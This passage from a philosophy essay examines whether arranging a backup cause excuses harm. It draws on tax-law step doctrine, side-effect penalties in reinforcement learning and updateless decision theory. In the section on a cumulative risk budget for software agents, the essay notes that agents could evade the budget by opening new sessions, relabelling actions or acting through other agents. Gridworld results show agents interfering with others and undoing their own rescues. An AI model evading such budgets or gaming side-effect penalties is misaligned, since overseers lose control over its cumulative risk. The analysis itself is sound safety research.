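In Portmore's adaptation of the case, a player agrees to a game in which he will later take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or that box and an opaque one. When he agrees, he knows nothing about the opaque box, which might contain a large debt. It contains $1 if he intended from the start to take both boxes, and $1,000,001 if he didn't. He learns this before he has to choose. If he recklessly decided on both boxes at the start, he leaves with $1,001. If he decided only after learning that the opaque box was safe, he leaves with $1,001,001.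 His acts are the same in both cases, so a theory that ranks only courses of action can't require him to take the better route.

Portmore replies that a maximal option can include forming an intention as well as acting. We usually can't form intentions at will, but he thinks we have obligations about many things we can't do at will, such as believing what the evidence supports.

In *Binary act consequentialism*, Gustafsson (2024) defends comparing each voluntary act only with not doing it. He starts from the principle that an act ought to be done if and only if not doing it is wrong. A maximalist who ranks complete options needs another way to explain why merely *not* taking the best one is wrong, since "not taking it" isn't a complete option.

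Gustafsson's view faces an objection from Jacob Ross that resembles the Bobby Knight example. A grandfather is about to give a child arsenic by mistake. Giving her drain cleaner would be less bad, so it seems he ought to do that. Gustafsson answers that the grandfather should consider all the verdicts together, and that he can avoid doing anything wrong only by giving her water.

The same reply works for the irrigation case, if we treat the crop as the only thing at stake. "Doing neither" is one of Ada's options at time 1. The crop lives if she takes that option and dies if she doesn't, so failing to take it is wrong, however determined she is. Gustafsson and Portmore can therefore both condemn her conduct as a whole, although they disagree about how the verdicts on the individual acts relate to that verdict.

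### Intended, foreseen and exploited backups

The game with the boxes shows why a list of Ada's acts may not be enough. She could set the timer and shut the valve in at least three different frames of mind. Suppose that in each case the timer has no off switch and she would have shut the valve by hand even without the timer, so neither act is a but-for cause by itself.

- *Intended.* She sets the timer so that she will have an excuse for shutting the valve.
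- *Foreseen.* She sets the timer because she needs a dry pipe at time 3 to mend a joint. She knows that this will kill the crop. At time 2 the farmer insults her, and she shuts the valve in anger.
- *Exploited.* The story is the same, except that at time 1 she reasonably believes that the farmer has already harvested the crop. She learns the truth overnight. When he insults her, she shuts the valve, knowing that she can say it made no difference.

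| Reason to include the earlier act | Intended | Foreseen | Exploited | Newspaper interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She meant it to enable the later act | yes | no | no | no |
| She foresaw that it would supply the backup | yes | yes | no | no |
| She later relied on the backup it supplied | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Intention fits the ordinary idea of a plan best, but it clears Ada in the foreseen version, which seems wrong. If she had let the timer run, she would plainly have harmed the farmer, because a no-harm rule covers side effects. It would be strange if losing her temper an hour earlier cleared her. An agent could also fit timers to every valve in the district, each for a genuine maintenance reason, and so collect many excuses.

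Later reliance alone is too broad a test. It would count the newspaper interview as part of the plan as soon as Ada mentioned the rival, although nobody could have expected an interview to threaten the crop.

A reasonable compromise is to require both foresight and reliance. An earlier act then belongs to the same plan as a later one if the excuse for the later act depends on a backup that the earlier act supplied, and if the agent foresaw, or should have foreseen, that it would supply one. This test is close to Hruschka's secondary duty, but does not require that the agent wanted a defence. It stretches the word "plan", since in the foreseen version Ada never planned the two acts together.

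The exploited version is the hardest. Ada did nothing wrong at time 1, and by time 2 she could no longer save the crop. Under the compromise she is still excused, even though the timer was hers. That seems tolerable, because if the timer had run, we would have excused her because she didn't know about the crop. If she had still been able to disarm the timer when she learned the truth, she could have saved the crop at time 2, and we wouldn't need to consider what she did at time 1.

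### How tax courts join separate steps

American courts have an established way of handling a similar problem in tax cases. Under the *step transaction doctrine*, a court can treat several formally separate transactions as one when it decides how much tax is due. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of the typical taxpayer, who wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C only because the detour changes the tax. Courts use three tests, and the doctrine applies if the steps meet any one of them.

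**Binding commitment.** This test joins an early step to later ones only if there was a binding commitment to take them. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), the telephone company Pacific split off part of its business into a new company and at first distributed only a little over half of the new company's stock. To qualify for a tax exemption, it had to distribute all the stock, or at least the 80% that counted as control. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the first distribution as the start of a complete one, holding that a first step must be clearly identifiable as such when it is taken and that there must be a binding commitment to the rest.

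Ada passes this test easily. Setting the timer ensured that the valve would shut at time 3, but nothing committed her to shutting it at time 2. Under this test, anyone who acts alone can keep her steps separate by remaining free to stop. Courts have seldom used the test, according to The Tax Adviser, and case headnotes in Tax Notes describe the other two tests as the basic criteria.

Under the **end result** test, the court asks whether the steps were parts of one undertaking meant to reach a particular result. *True v. United States* (1999), decided by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, concerned a Wyoming family with oil and ranching businesses. When the family bought ranches, one of its oil companies bought the land and traded it to another of its oil companies for productive oil and gas leases. The second company gave the land to the family members, who put it into their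 ranching partnership. Through these exchanges, the cost of the land, which the family could not write off, became the cost of leases, which it could.

The family admitted that it had always intended the partnership to end up with the land, so the Tenth Circuit treated the partnership as the direct buyer. The family also used the detour to have the parents pay a larger share, but the court regarded this as a financing detail and not as a different goal. The relevant intention was to reach the result through these steps, whether or not the family also wanted to avoid tax, which is lawful in itself.

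If Ada both set the timer and shut the valve to kill the crop, the two acts belong to one plan under this test. A judge wouldn't have to prove that she wanted an excuse, and the verdict would be the same if she had added the timer merely to make sure the crop died. But the test doesn't link the acts in the foreseen version, in which she set the timer to mend a joint and shut the valve out of anger.

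The remedy is as useful as the test. A court that joins the steps taxes the family as though it had taken the direct route. Ada's direct route to killing the crop would have been to shut the valve without a timer, and shutting it would then have been an ordinary but-for cause of the crop's death.

Under the **interdependence** test, the court asks whether any one step would have been fruitless without the rest. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a buyer held options on three parcels of land, and the owners claimed charitable deductions for selling at bargain prices. The tax authorities argued that the transfers were interdependent. The court disagreed because the buyer didn't have to acquire all three parcels and could exercise any option separately, depending on what funding Congress provided.

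This test fits redundant causes badly because it requires steps that depend on one another, and either the timer or the hand could have produced the outcome alone. The Tenth Circuit also quotes a version in which the question is whether the person would have taken one step without contemplating the others. Under that version, the answer again depends on what Ada would have done without the timer.

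To keep the test objective, the court compared the family's steps with what one would expect in genuine business, and that part of the test does help here. An oil company with no interest in ranching would not normally trade productive leases for a ranch. Nor would someone who has fitted a reliable timer normally shut the valve by hand an hour before the timer runs. That Ada did so is a good reason to ask her for an explanation, though it doesn't prove that she was arranging an excuse.

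### A backup set up by a delegate

Suppose Ada has an assistant fit the timer. Her plan contains only her own acts, so it includes her asking him but not his fitting the timer. The crop would have lived if she had neither asked him nor shut the valve. Under the removal test, her plan therefore harmed the crop, even though his act doesn't count as hers.

The more freedom a delegate has, the harder it is to treat the steps as parts of one plan. The True family also had two companies that acquired oil and gas leases and passed them on to its production companies. When the family acquired a lease, it did not know which company would take it, and a family member testified that the lease could have gone to an outsider. The Tenth Circuit sent that part of the case back for trial because it was unclear whether the two companies were ordinary brokers or mere conduits. In *Blake v. C.I.R.*, a man gave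 stock to a fund, expecting it to buy his yacht. He argued that the gift and the purchase were separate because the fund's directors were free to refuse.

Ada could point out that her assistant was free to leave the timer in its box. He may therefore share the responsibility, but that doesn't help her much if she fully expected him to fit it. She has a better defence if he knew what she wanted and fitted the timer without being asked, because there is then no earlier act of hers to remove. Two people who understood each other well enough could divide the work, with one always setting timers and the other always shutting valves. A test restricted to one agent's acts would miss this, and copies of a single agent could do the same without communicating.

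### A plan that changes halfway

Suppose the timer has an off switch, and Ada sets it as a trial, intending to switch it off the next morning. When morning comes, she decides she would rather see the crop die and shuts the valve by hand. Whether she should have set the timer depends on what she could control at time 1.

Portmore discusses a similar case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts the invitation, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. Portmore thinks Procrastinate should accept if resolving now to write the review would ensure that he writes it. If nothing he resolves now would make any difference, accepting and then writing the review isn't yet one of his options, and he should decline.

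An earlier draft by Portmore (2015), *Morality, Rationality, and Performance Entailment*, also limits our options to what we can control. A boxer can choose to punch a bag softly, but he can't choose to punch it with exactly 113.1052 newtons of force, so he can't be obligated to punch it with exactly that force.

On this view, Ada was allowed to set the timer if a firm resolution to disarm it would have lasted the night. In that case, she first did wrong in the morning, when she could still have saved the crop. If no resolution of hers would have lasted, she should not have set the timer.

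A change of mind can also go the other way. Suppose Ada sets a timer with no off switch to kill the crop and regrets it overnight. At time 2 the pipe bursts, and she has to shut the valve to keep a neighbour's house from flooding. She foresaw the backup, but her defence for shutting the valve is that it prevented the flood, and she would have that defence even without the timer. The compromise therefore treats the two acts separately. She is still to blame for trying to kill the crop, but she had a good reason for shutting the valve, which is what killed it.

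### Hidden connections and missing records

*Gordon* requires a first step to be clearly identifiable when it is taken. This rule makes sense where people benefit from having their steps joined, because it stops them from inventing a connection afterwards. But Ada benefits from having her steps kept apart, so the same rule would reward her for hiding the connection.

A test of intention also gives the person being judged a reason to say as little as possible. The True family lost on the ranches partly because it admitted its intentions, and won a trial on the leases partly because of testimony that it had no particular recipient in mind. It is easier to show that someone foresaw a backup than that she wanted one. An engineer who fits a timer to the only pipe on a farm can hardly deny knowing what it will do, and she should have to explain why she then shut the valve herself.

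Ada may also have kept no record and sincerely forgotten, by time 2, that she set the timer. This doesn't change what she foresaw at time 1, and if she later learns about the timer and cites it in her defence, she is still relying on her own earlier act. But if nobody can find out who fitted the timer, a judge can't tell whether the backup was arranged or found. He then has to decide whether to give Ada the benefit of the doubt, which would give her a reason to keep no records next time.

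## Choosing when to evaluate and what to compare with

A judge who has decided that setting the timer and shutting the valve belong to one plan must still choose what to compare the plan with and when the comparison branches off from what really happened. In the original irrigation case the timer never failed, so each choice led to a plain yes or no. If we add uncertainty, we can see how much harm each act is counted as causing under each choice.

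### The irrigation case with numbers

Suppose the crop is worth 100 to the farmer. There is a 20% chance that a drought will destroy it whatever Ada does. Her timer now works with probability 0.9, whether or not there is a drought. Shutting the valve by hand always kills the crop.

If Ada does nothing, the crop's expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If she sets the timer and then leaves the valve alone, the crop survives only if there is no drought and the timer fails, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8. If she shuts the valve by hand, the expected value is 0, with or without a timer.

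| Act or plan | Compared with | Value in the comparison | Value given the act or plan | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shutting the valve, judged at time 2 | leaving the valve alone while the timer runs | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| setting the timer, if Ada then does nothing | doing nothing at all | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| setting the timer, if she shuts the valve either way | shutting the valve with no timer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
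| the whole plan, judged at time 1 | doing nothing at all | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The first row gives Ada a weaker version of her excuse. She can no longer say that shutting the valve made no difference, but she can say that it made very little. In the third row, the more determined Ada can make a similar claim about the timer. If we accept both claims, her two acts together did 8 units of harm, although the plan did the farmer 80 units of harm.

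### Why 72 and 8 add up to 80

The second row doesn't have this problem, since 72 and 8 add up to exactly the harm of the plan. This is no accident. Let *V*₀ be the crop's expected value if Ada does nothing from the start. Let *V*₁ be its value if she sets the timer and does nothing afterwards, and *V*₂ its value if she sets the timer, shuts the valve, and does nothing afterwards. Then:

- harm of setting the timer = *V*₀ − *V*₁ = 80 − 8 = 72
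- harm of shutting the valve = *V*₁ − *V*₂ = 8 − 0 = 8
- harm of the plan = *V*₀ − *V*₂ = 80 − 0 = 80

When we add the first two lines, *V*₁ cancels out. It cancels because "Ada sets the timer and then does nothing" and "Ada does nothing at time 2, with the timer already running" describe the same course of events. The same thing happens in a plan with *n* acts:

(*V*₀ − *V*₁) + (*V*₁ − *V*₂) + … + (*V*ₙ₋₁ − *V*ₙ) = *V*₀ − *V*ₙ

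If we compare each act in a plan with doing nothing from then on, and assume that the agent does nothing after the act, the expected harms of the acts add up to the expected harm of the plan.

Ada therefore can't lower the total by buying a better timer. If the timer works with probability *r*, setting it does 80*r* units of harm and shutting the valve does 80(1 − *r*), which always add up to 80. A better timer only moves harm from the later act to the earlier one. When *r* = 1, setting the timer does all the harm, as in the original case.

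New information can change the total on a particular day, but not the average. Suppose Ada hears a perfect weather forecast between her two acts. If it predicts a drought, shutting the valve costs the farmer nothing. If it doesn't, the crop is worth 10 with the timer running, and shutting the valve costs him 10. The total is then 72 or 82, and the average is 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 82 = 80. (Someone who judged Ada from before any information arrived would use only the average.)

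The result also requires that repairs count as negative harm. If the timer has an off switch and Ada uses it, the crop's value rises from 8 back to 80, so switching the timer off does −72 units of harm. The total is then 0, which is right because the farmer has lost nothing. Many measures of harm replace negative amounts with zero, so they would give a total of 72 even if she set the timer and then switched it off.

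### Ten small steps

Nearly every act carries some risk to someone, so a workable no-harm rule may have to tolerate small expected harms. Suppose it permits any act that does no more than 10 units of harm. The rule then permits shutting the valve at time 2, but setting the timer far exceeds the limit, so the rule stops Ada at time 1.

She can get around this limit by building the timer in nine steps. Each step raises the chance that the timer works by 0.1, until it works nine times out of ten.

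| Act | Value if she stops before it | Value if she stops after it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 (reliability 0.1) | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| step 2 (reliability 0.2) | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| steps 3 to 8 | 64 | 16 | 8 each |
| step 9 (reliability 0.9) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| shutting the valve by hand | 8 | 0 | 8 |

All ten acts pass, but the crop still dies. Lowering the limit only means that Ada needs more steps. With a limit of 1, she could improve the timer in 99 steps of 0.01 and then shut the valve, and each act would count as 0.8 against the limit.

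The limit can also be too strict. Suppose Ada shuts the valve for ten minutes to change a washer, then reopens it. If we assume she does nothing after shutting it, that act leaves the farmer 80 worse off, and reopening the valve restores the 80. The whole job harms nobody, but the rule would forbid her to start it.

Both mistakes disappear if the limit applies to the total. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) develops such a system for software agents that make payments, send emails or change databases. Each such action carries a charge equal to the difference in risk between taking the action and taking a safe default instead. For "send email", the default might be "save draft". The contract fixes the defaults in advance so that nobody can see the charge and then choose a default that lowers it.

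The agent starts with a budget. It may act only if a cautious estimate of the charge fits within what is left, and the system then deducts that estimate. With a budget of 10, Ada could take the first step for 8, but would have only 2 left for the second.

Chen also proves that an agent can't reduce its total charge by splitting an action into smaller ones. The proof is the cancellation we just used. Each charge is the increase in a quantity that depends on cumulative exposure, so the total depends only on the starting and ending exposure.

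The theorem holds only within what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, such as one legal entity, one time window and one category of action. It also assumes that the agent's earlier acts affect the risk only through the exposure that the system tracks. Chen warns that an agent might still get around a cumulative budget by opening new sessions, relabelling its actions or working through other agents. Ada could similarly take one step a year, or record the steps as routine maintenance. So although the budget removes the advantage of small steps, somebody still has to decide which steps to add together. The paper is a set of theorems, and Chen leaves the testing to companion papers.

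Another result in the paper is that, under some technical conditions, the charge for an act is above zero if the act creates a possible loss that no later conduct could largely remove. Leaving out the off switch therefore guarantees Ada a charge at time 1 here, although it helped her on other accounts.

Chen does not claim that these charges are the only reasonable way to divide a loss, and mentions the Shapley value as an alternative. It averages each act's effect over every order in which the acts could have occurred. For Ada's original two acts, it assigns 36 to the timer and 44 to the hand. If she builds the timer in nine steps, it assigns 4 to each step and still 44 to the hand, so the last act exceeds a limit of 10 however many steps she uses to build the timer. But we need a list of the acts to include before we can calculate a Shapley value.

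### Three baselines

So far, the comparison has always been with doing nothing. Computer scientists have studied other baselines for a practical purpose. They want to stop a reinforcement learning agent, which is a program that learns by trial and error to earn rewards, from doing damage that its designers never thought to forbid. If the task is to carry a box across a room, the agent should not break a vase on the way. A common method subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

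total reward = task reward − β × (deviation from the baseline)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure deviation from it. They compare three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
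- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gets a penalty for changes that other people or natural events cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. In their example, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. If we judged Ada by this baseline, we would blame her for the drought. She could also improve her record by stopping the farmer from harvesting his own crop.

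The inaction baseline avoids interference, because the customer also eats the sushi in the comparison, where the agent does nothing. But it can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own good work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt and break. The vase is broken in the comparison, so keeping it intact counts as a continuing deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to end that deviation.

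The stepwise baseline counts each change once, when the agent makes it, so it gives the agent no reason to undo anything. But it can miss delayed effects. If Ada sets the timer and walks away, there is no penalty at time 1 because the crop is still alive. There is also no penalty when the timer kills the crop at time 3, because it would have died whether or not she did something at that moment.

To catch delayed effects, researchers add *inaction rollouts*. They predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compare the two predictions. We got 72 for setting the timer and 8 for shutting the valve this way.

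### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. In the sushi world, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal, which it could reach just as quickly without touching the sushi. In the vase world, it earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner.

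They combined each baseline with several measures of deviation. Their own measure, relative reachability, looks at every possible state of the world and asks how much harder it has become for the agent to get there:

deviation = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(baseline; *x*) − *R*(actual; *x*), 0)

Here *R*(*s*; *x*) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent can get from *s* to *x* more quickly. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. The agents that used relative reachability in this form behaved as follows:

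| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | took the sushi away | left it alone | left it alone |
| vase | rescued the vase | rescued it, then put it back | rescued the vase |
| box | kept the box out of the corner | kept it out | kept it out |

In the sushi and vase worlds, a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. On a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one, agents with the wrong baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. In the box world, however, the agent with no penalty also scored 0.

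Offsetting also depended on the measure of deviation. One version of relative reachability ignored how long a change would take to reverse and penalised only losses of reachability. The agent could always put the vase back, so rescuing it incurred no penalty that the agent could remove by offsetting.

These results show what each penalty could do under favourable conditions that a designer would not have outside a simulation. For every agent, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on their own measure of good behaviour, which the agent never saw. They also supplied a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

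### The open door

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommended the inaction baseline from the start of the episode instead of the stepwise one, because the stepwise baseline has a problem that rollouts don't solve. For example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent gets the full penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's total penalty, even though it saves the vase.

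The irrigation timer with an off switch is an example of this. Ada receives a penalty of 72 when she sets the timer. If the measure ignores improvements, disarming the timer does not reduce her penalty. A measure that penalises every change, good or bad, would add another 72 when she disarmed it.

Closing the door also undoes the agent's earlier act, so Krakovna and colleagues conclude that offsetting is sometimes desirable, depending on whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Saving the vase on the belt was the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. They suggest allowing all offsetting and using the task reward to protect what the agent was supposed to achieve, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact.

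The summation result makes the choice between these baselines look less fundamental. If repairs earned full credit, the stepwise harms with rollouts would add up to the harm measured from the start, so the two baselines would give the same total. They differ because the stepwise penalties give no credit for repairs. But crediting repairs creates a problem for a no-harm rule. If a stranger has shut the valve, and Ada opens it and then shuts it again, her total harm is zero. Someone who thinks that she may not undo her own rescue, as the subset check by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel implies, would have to judge her last act separately.

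The 2020 experiments did not include the door, so this argument rests on the example. They tested a new method that rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, but counts only tasks that would still have been achievable if it had done nothing from the start. In the worlds where the researchers could calculate this reward exactly, the agent neither interfered nor caused side effects. When a neural network approximated the reward, adding the do-nothing baseline cut interference in the sushi world from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. In the largest world, that agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no such reward.

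### When doing nothing is dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that inaction can be a poor standard. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Spilling coffee over the seats is then free, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that starting the comparison earlier may not help, since an agent might take over the wheel from a human when the car is already moving. (This is David Lindner, who is not the Lindner of the work on moral plans.)

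The choice of baseline matters for anyone with a continuing duty. Suppose the valve closes by itself every night and Ada's job is to open it in the morning. If the baseline is inaction, nothing she does to the crop can harm the farmer, because the crop would die if she did nothing. The baseline has to include her doing her job, which raises the same dispute as the default utilities in formal definitions of harm.

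One possible answer is to compare the agent with a stand-in. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent's performance with that of one that always hands the decision to a human. A competent engineer in Ada's place would open the valve every morning, so by this standard Ada harms the farmer by leaving it shut. But the result still depends on when the stand-in takes over. The crop is worth 80 if the stand-in starts at time 1, and 8 if it starts at time 2 without knowing about the timer.

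Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans also object to inaction rollouts. A rollout that lets the agent jump but not land will make every jump look dangerous, the same problem Ada had with the washer. They suggest predicting an act's effects from what the agent would actually do next, and using inaction only for the baseline.

That solves the washer problem, because we can foresee that Ada will open the valve again. But the summation no longer works, because setting the timer now counts for 80, since she goes on to shut the valve, and shutting it counts for another 8. Worse, if she posts a letter before she carries out the plan, posting the letter also counts for 80, because in the comparison she does nothing all day.

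We could instead use Ada's real intentions on both sides of the comparison. The letter then adds nothing to the total. However, the timer also adds nothing for the determined Ada, whose total is 8, while the total is 88 for the timid Ada, who would not shut the valve without a timer.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing throughout that period. If the period runs from time 1 to time 3, Ada's plan does 80 units of harm. The agent may still offset its own acts within the period, and the comparison misses anything that happens after the period ends. Naiff and Goel accept some offsetting in the short term, because a robot that opens a door to go shopping should close it afterwards. They worry more about long periods. If Ada dug an irrigation channel ten years ago, a comparison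 that starts before then might lead her to fill it in, although the farmer now depends on it.

A 2022 method by Griffin and colleagues penalizes each step by the change in distance from the baseline. As in the summation result, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the final state. Damage that the agent repairs before the final state therefore adds nothing to the total.

### Averages and particular days

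Researchers also disagree about how to treat luck. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who comes into a room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. They want the agent to leave the person alone if the person is going to knock it over, but otherwise to avoid breaking it. This requires holding chance events fixed in the comparison, so that the person knocks over the vase in both versions of events or in neither. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

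Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans take up Armstrong and Levinstein's opposite suggestion, that we should compare probabilities. In a chaotic world, almost any act changes the details of what follows, including the weather. If we compared two particular histories, we would therefore blame the agent for enormous but meaningless changes.

If we hold chance fixed for Ada at time 2, shutting the valve either leaves the farmer 100 worse off or makes no difference to him. It leaves him worse off only if there is no drought and the timer would have failed, which has a probability of 0.08, so his average loss is still 8. A court deciding on compensation may prefer to use the loss in the particular history, if it can find out whether the timer would have worked. A rule for what Ada may do has to use probabilities, because at time 2 she doesn't know which history she is in.

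### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers keep the older baselines and change other parts of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline because it counts each effect once and never penalises an agent for doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals. The new paper adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent runs to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur, but neither the limit nor the weight determines when the comparison should begin.

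*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options, not the interests of the person it might harm. This seems right. If Ada has no use for a living crop, killing it may hardly reduce what she can do. The paper instead first limits harm to the recipient, then lets the agent pursue its own goals within that limit. The baselines from the work on side effects don't depend on the agent's options, so we can keep them and measure the crop's value to the farmer, as the numbers for Ada do.

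### The timer and the rival

To compare a backup Ada arranged with one she found, suppose again that she sets no timer, but that the farmer's rival will shut the valve at time 3 with probability 0.9. If Ada does nothing, the crop is worth 8. If she shuts the valve, it is worth 0.

| Comparison | Timer, then hand | Rival on his way, then hand |
|---|---|---|
| with the living crop at the start | 100 | 100 |
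| with doing nothing from time 1 | 80 | 8 |
| each act with doing nothing, and inaction afterwards | 72 + 8 | 8 |
| each act, with the determined Ada's later acts held fixed | 0 + 8 | 8 |
| the final act only, judged at time 2 | 8 | 8 |

If we use the starting state as the baseline, neither backup reduces the harm attributed to Ada. Anyone who thinks that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper may like that result. But in the rival's case, this baseline would also attribute a loss of 92 to Ada if she stayed at home, even though the rival and the drought would have caused that loss without her.

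A judge who begins at time 2 makes the opposite mistake and credits her with the benefit in both cases. The comparisons in the second and third rows distinguish the two cases because they begin before the timer is running.

The comparison therefore has to begin before Ada's first contribution to the backup. If she built the timer in nine steps and the judge starts comparing after the fifth, the crop is already down to 40, so he will find only 40 units of harm. Each step he misses reduces the harm he finds by 8 units.

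Measuring harm this way also helps with backups that are partly arranged and partly found. Suppose there was already a 30% chance that the rival would come, and Ada raised it to 90% by telling him where the valve was. Before she told him, the crop was worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56. Telling him reduced that to 8, and shutting the valve reduced it to 0. Her plan did 56 units of harm, 48 by telling him and 8 by shutting the valve. The other 24 of the original 80 was the expected loss from the rival before she said anything.

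## Testing the policy instead of the plan

A judge who starts the comparison before Ada's first contribution to the backup has to find that contribution, but sometimes there isn't one. The backup may exist only because of how Ada would respond to certain situations, even though she did nothing to set it up. Removing acts from her plan then won't save the crop, so the judge has to change Ada's policy instead, along with everything that depends on it. We can call this a policy-level counterfactual.

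### Two copies of one program

Suppose a water authority replaces Ada with a computer program, which it installs in two controllers, East and West. Each operates a valve on the same pipe, and closing either valve is enough to cut off the farmer's water. One morning both controllers get the same pressure reading, and the program responds to that reading by closing the valve. Both valves close and the crop dies.

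| What we change | East valve | West valve | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | closed | closed | dies |
| East's response only | open | closed | dies |
| West's response only | closed | open | dies |
| the program's response to this reading | open | open | lives |

A defender of East can point to the second row, and a defender of West can point to the third. Testing their plans doesn't answer this excuse. East's plan is a single act, and the crop dies with or without it. We have no good reason to add West's closure to East's plan, because neither copy set up the other or knew about it.

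But the second and third rows show two copies of a program responding differently to the same reading, which can't happen unless one of the controllers is faulty. In the fourth row, the response itself changes, so both valves stay open and the excuse no longer applies to either copy.

Feit's principle would also remove both closures, because they are the smallest group of events whose absence would have helped the farmer. The policy test removes them because they come from the same rule. The difference matters in Parfit's original case, where X and Y shoot the same man. If each acts for his own reasons, changing X's policy has no effect on Y's shot, so neither fails the policy test.

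We may not always need to judge the copies. If the authority would otherwise have installed a program that leaves the valves open at this reading, its choice of program was an ordinary but-for cause of the loss. The policy test matters more when nobody chose the agent's policy, or when we want the program itself to follow a no-harm rule.

### A rival who knows what Ada would do

Other people can predict a policy and act on that prediction. Suppose the farmer's rival wants the crop dead but would prefer not to kill it himself. He knows that if Ada sees somebody on his way to shut a valve, she shuts it first, because she thinks her doing so no longer makes any difference. So he sets out for the field, and Ada sees him coming and shuts the valve. If she had held back, he would have shut it himself.

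If we look only at Ada's acts, this is a found backup, because she did nothing before time 2, and by then the crop was going to die anyway. But if her policy had been to leave the valve alone no matter who was coming, the rival would have stayed at home and the crop would have lived. So we find a harm when we test her policy that we miss when we test her plan.

This test could also count too much as harm. Suppose a second rival hates honest engineers and ruins the fields of any farmer who employs one. If Ada had been dishonest, the crop would have survived, so her honesty seems to have caused the loss. A sensible limit is to require foresight and reliance, as we did when deciding which acts belong to a plan. Ada then breaks the rule only if she could have foreseen that her policy would create the backup and her excuse relies on that backup. An honest engineer who never touches the valve doesn't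 need an excuse, so she doesn't break the rule. Ada may escape blame the first time the rival exploits her habit, but not if she learns about it and keeps the habit.

A policy can also cover situations that never arise. Suppose Ada would shut the valve if the farmer insulted her, and there is a 10% chance that he will. If the crop is worth 100, her policy gives him an expected loss of 10. He doesn't insult her, so she never touches the valve. She passes any test of her plan, because the plan contains no acts, but she would fail if her policy were judged in advance, even though her disposition did no damage. An agent choosing a policy needs to consider every situation she might face, but a judge looking back could reasonably ignore those that never arose, unless somebody responded to what she would have done in them.

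### Updateless decision theory

Some decision theorists also compare policies instead of acts, for reasons unrelated to no-harm rules. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) considers an agent that is a program, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and must return an output Y. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on X. Any other program that runs S on X also gets Y, and programs that contain a different but logically equivalent routine will behave accordingly. Dai treats the physical world as another program that runs S, perhaps in several places.

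In the two-valve case, S runs on the pressure reading twice, once for East and once for West. Changing its output changes both results, so S has to choose between the first and last rows of the table.

Dai's theory also leaves out the usual step of updating, in which an agent revises her probabilities after learning something. He illustrates this with the Counterfactual Mugging problem. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. An agent who would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one who would refuse always has $100. Under the theory, she should therefore pay, even after she has seen the coin land heads and knows she will get nothing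 in return.

The two leading theories are causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they would be evidence for. An agent following either theory would refuse to pay once the coin had landed heads, even though it would have favoured agreeing to pay beforehand, according to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published his theory.

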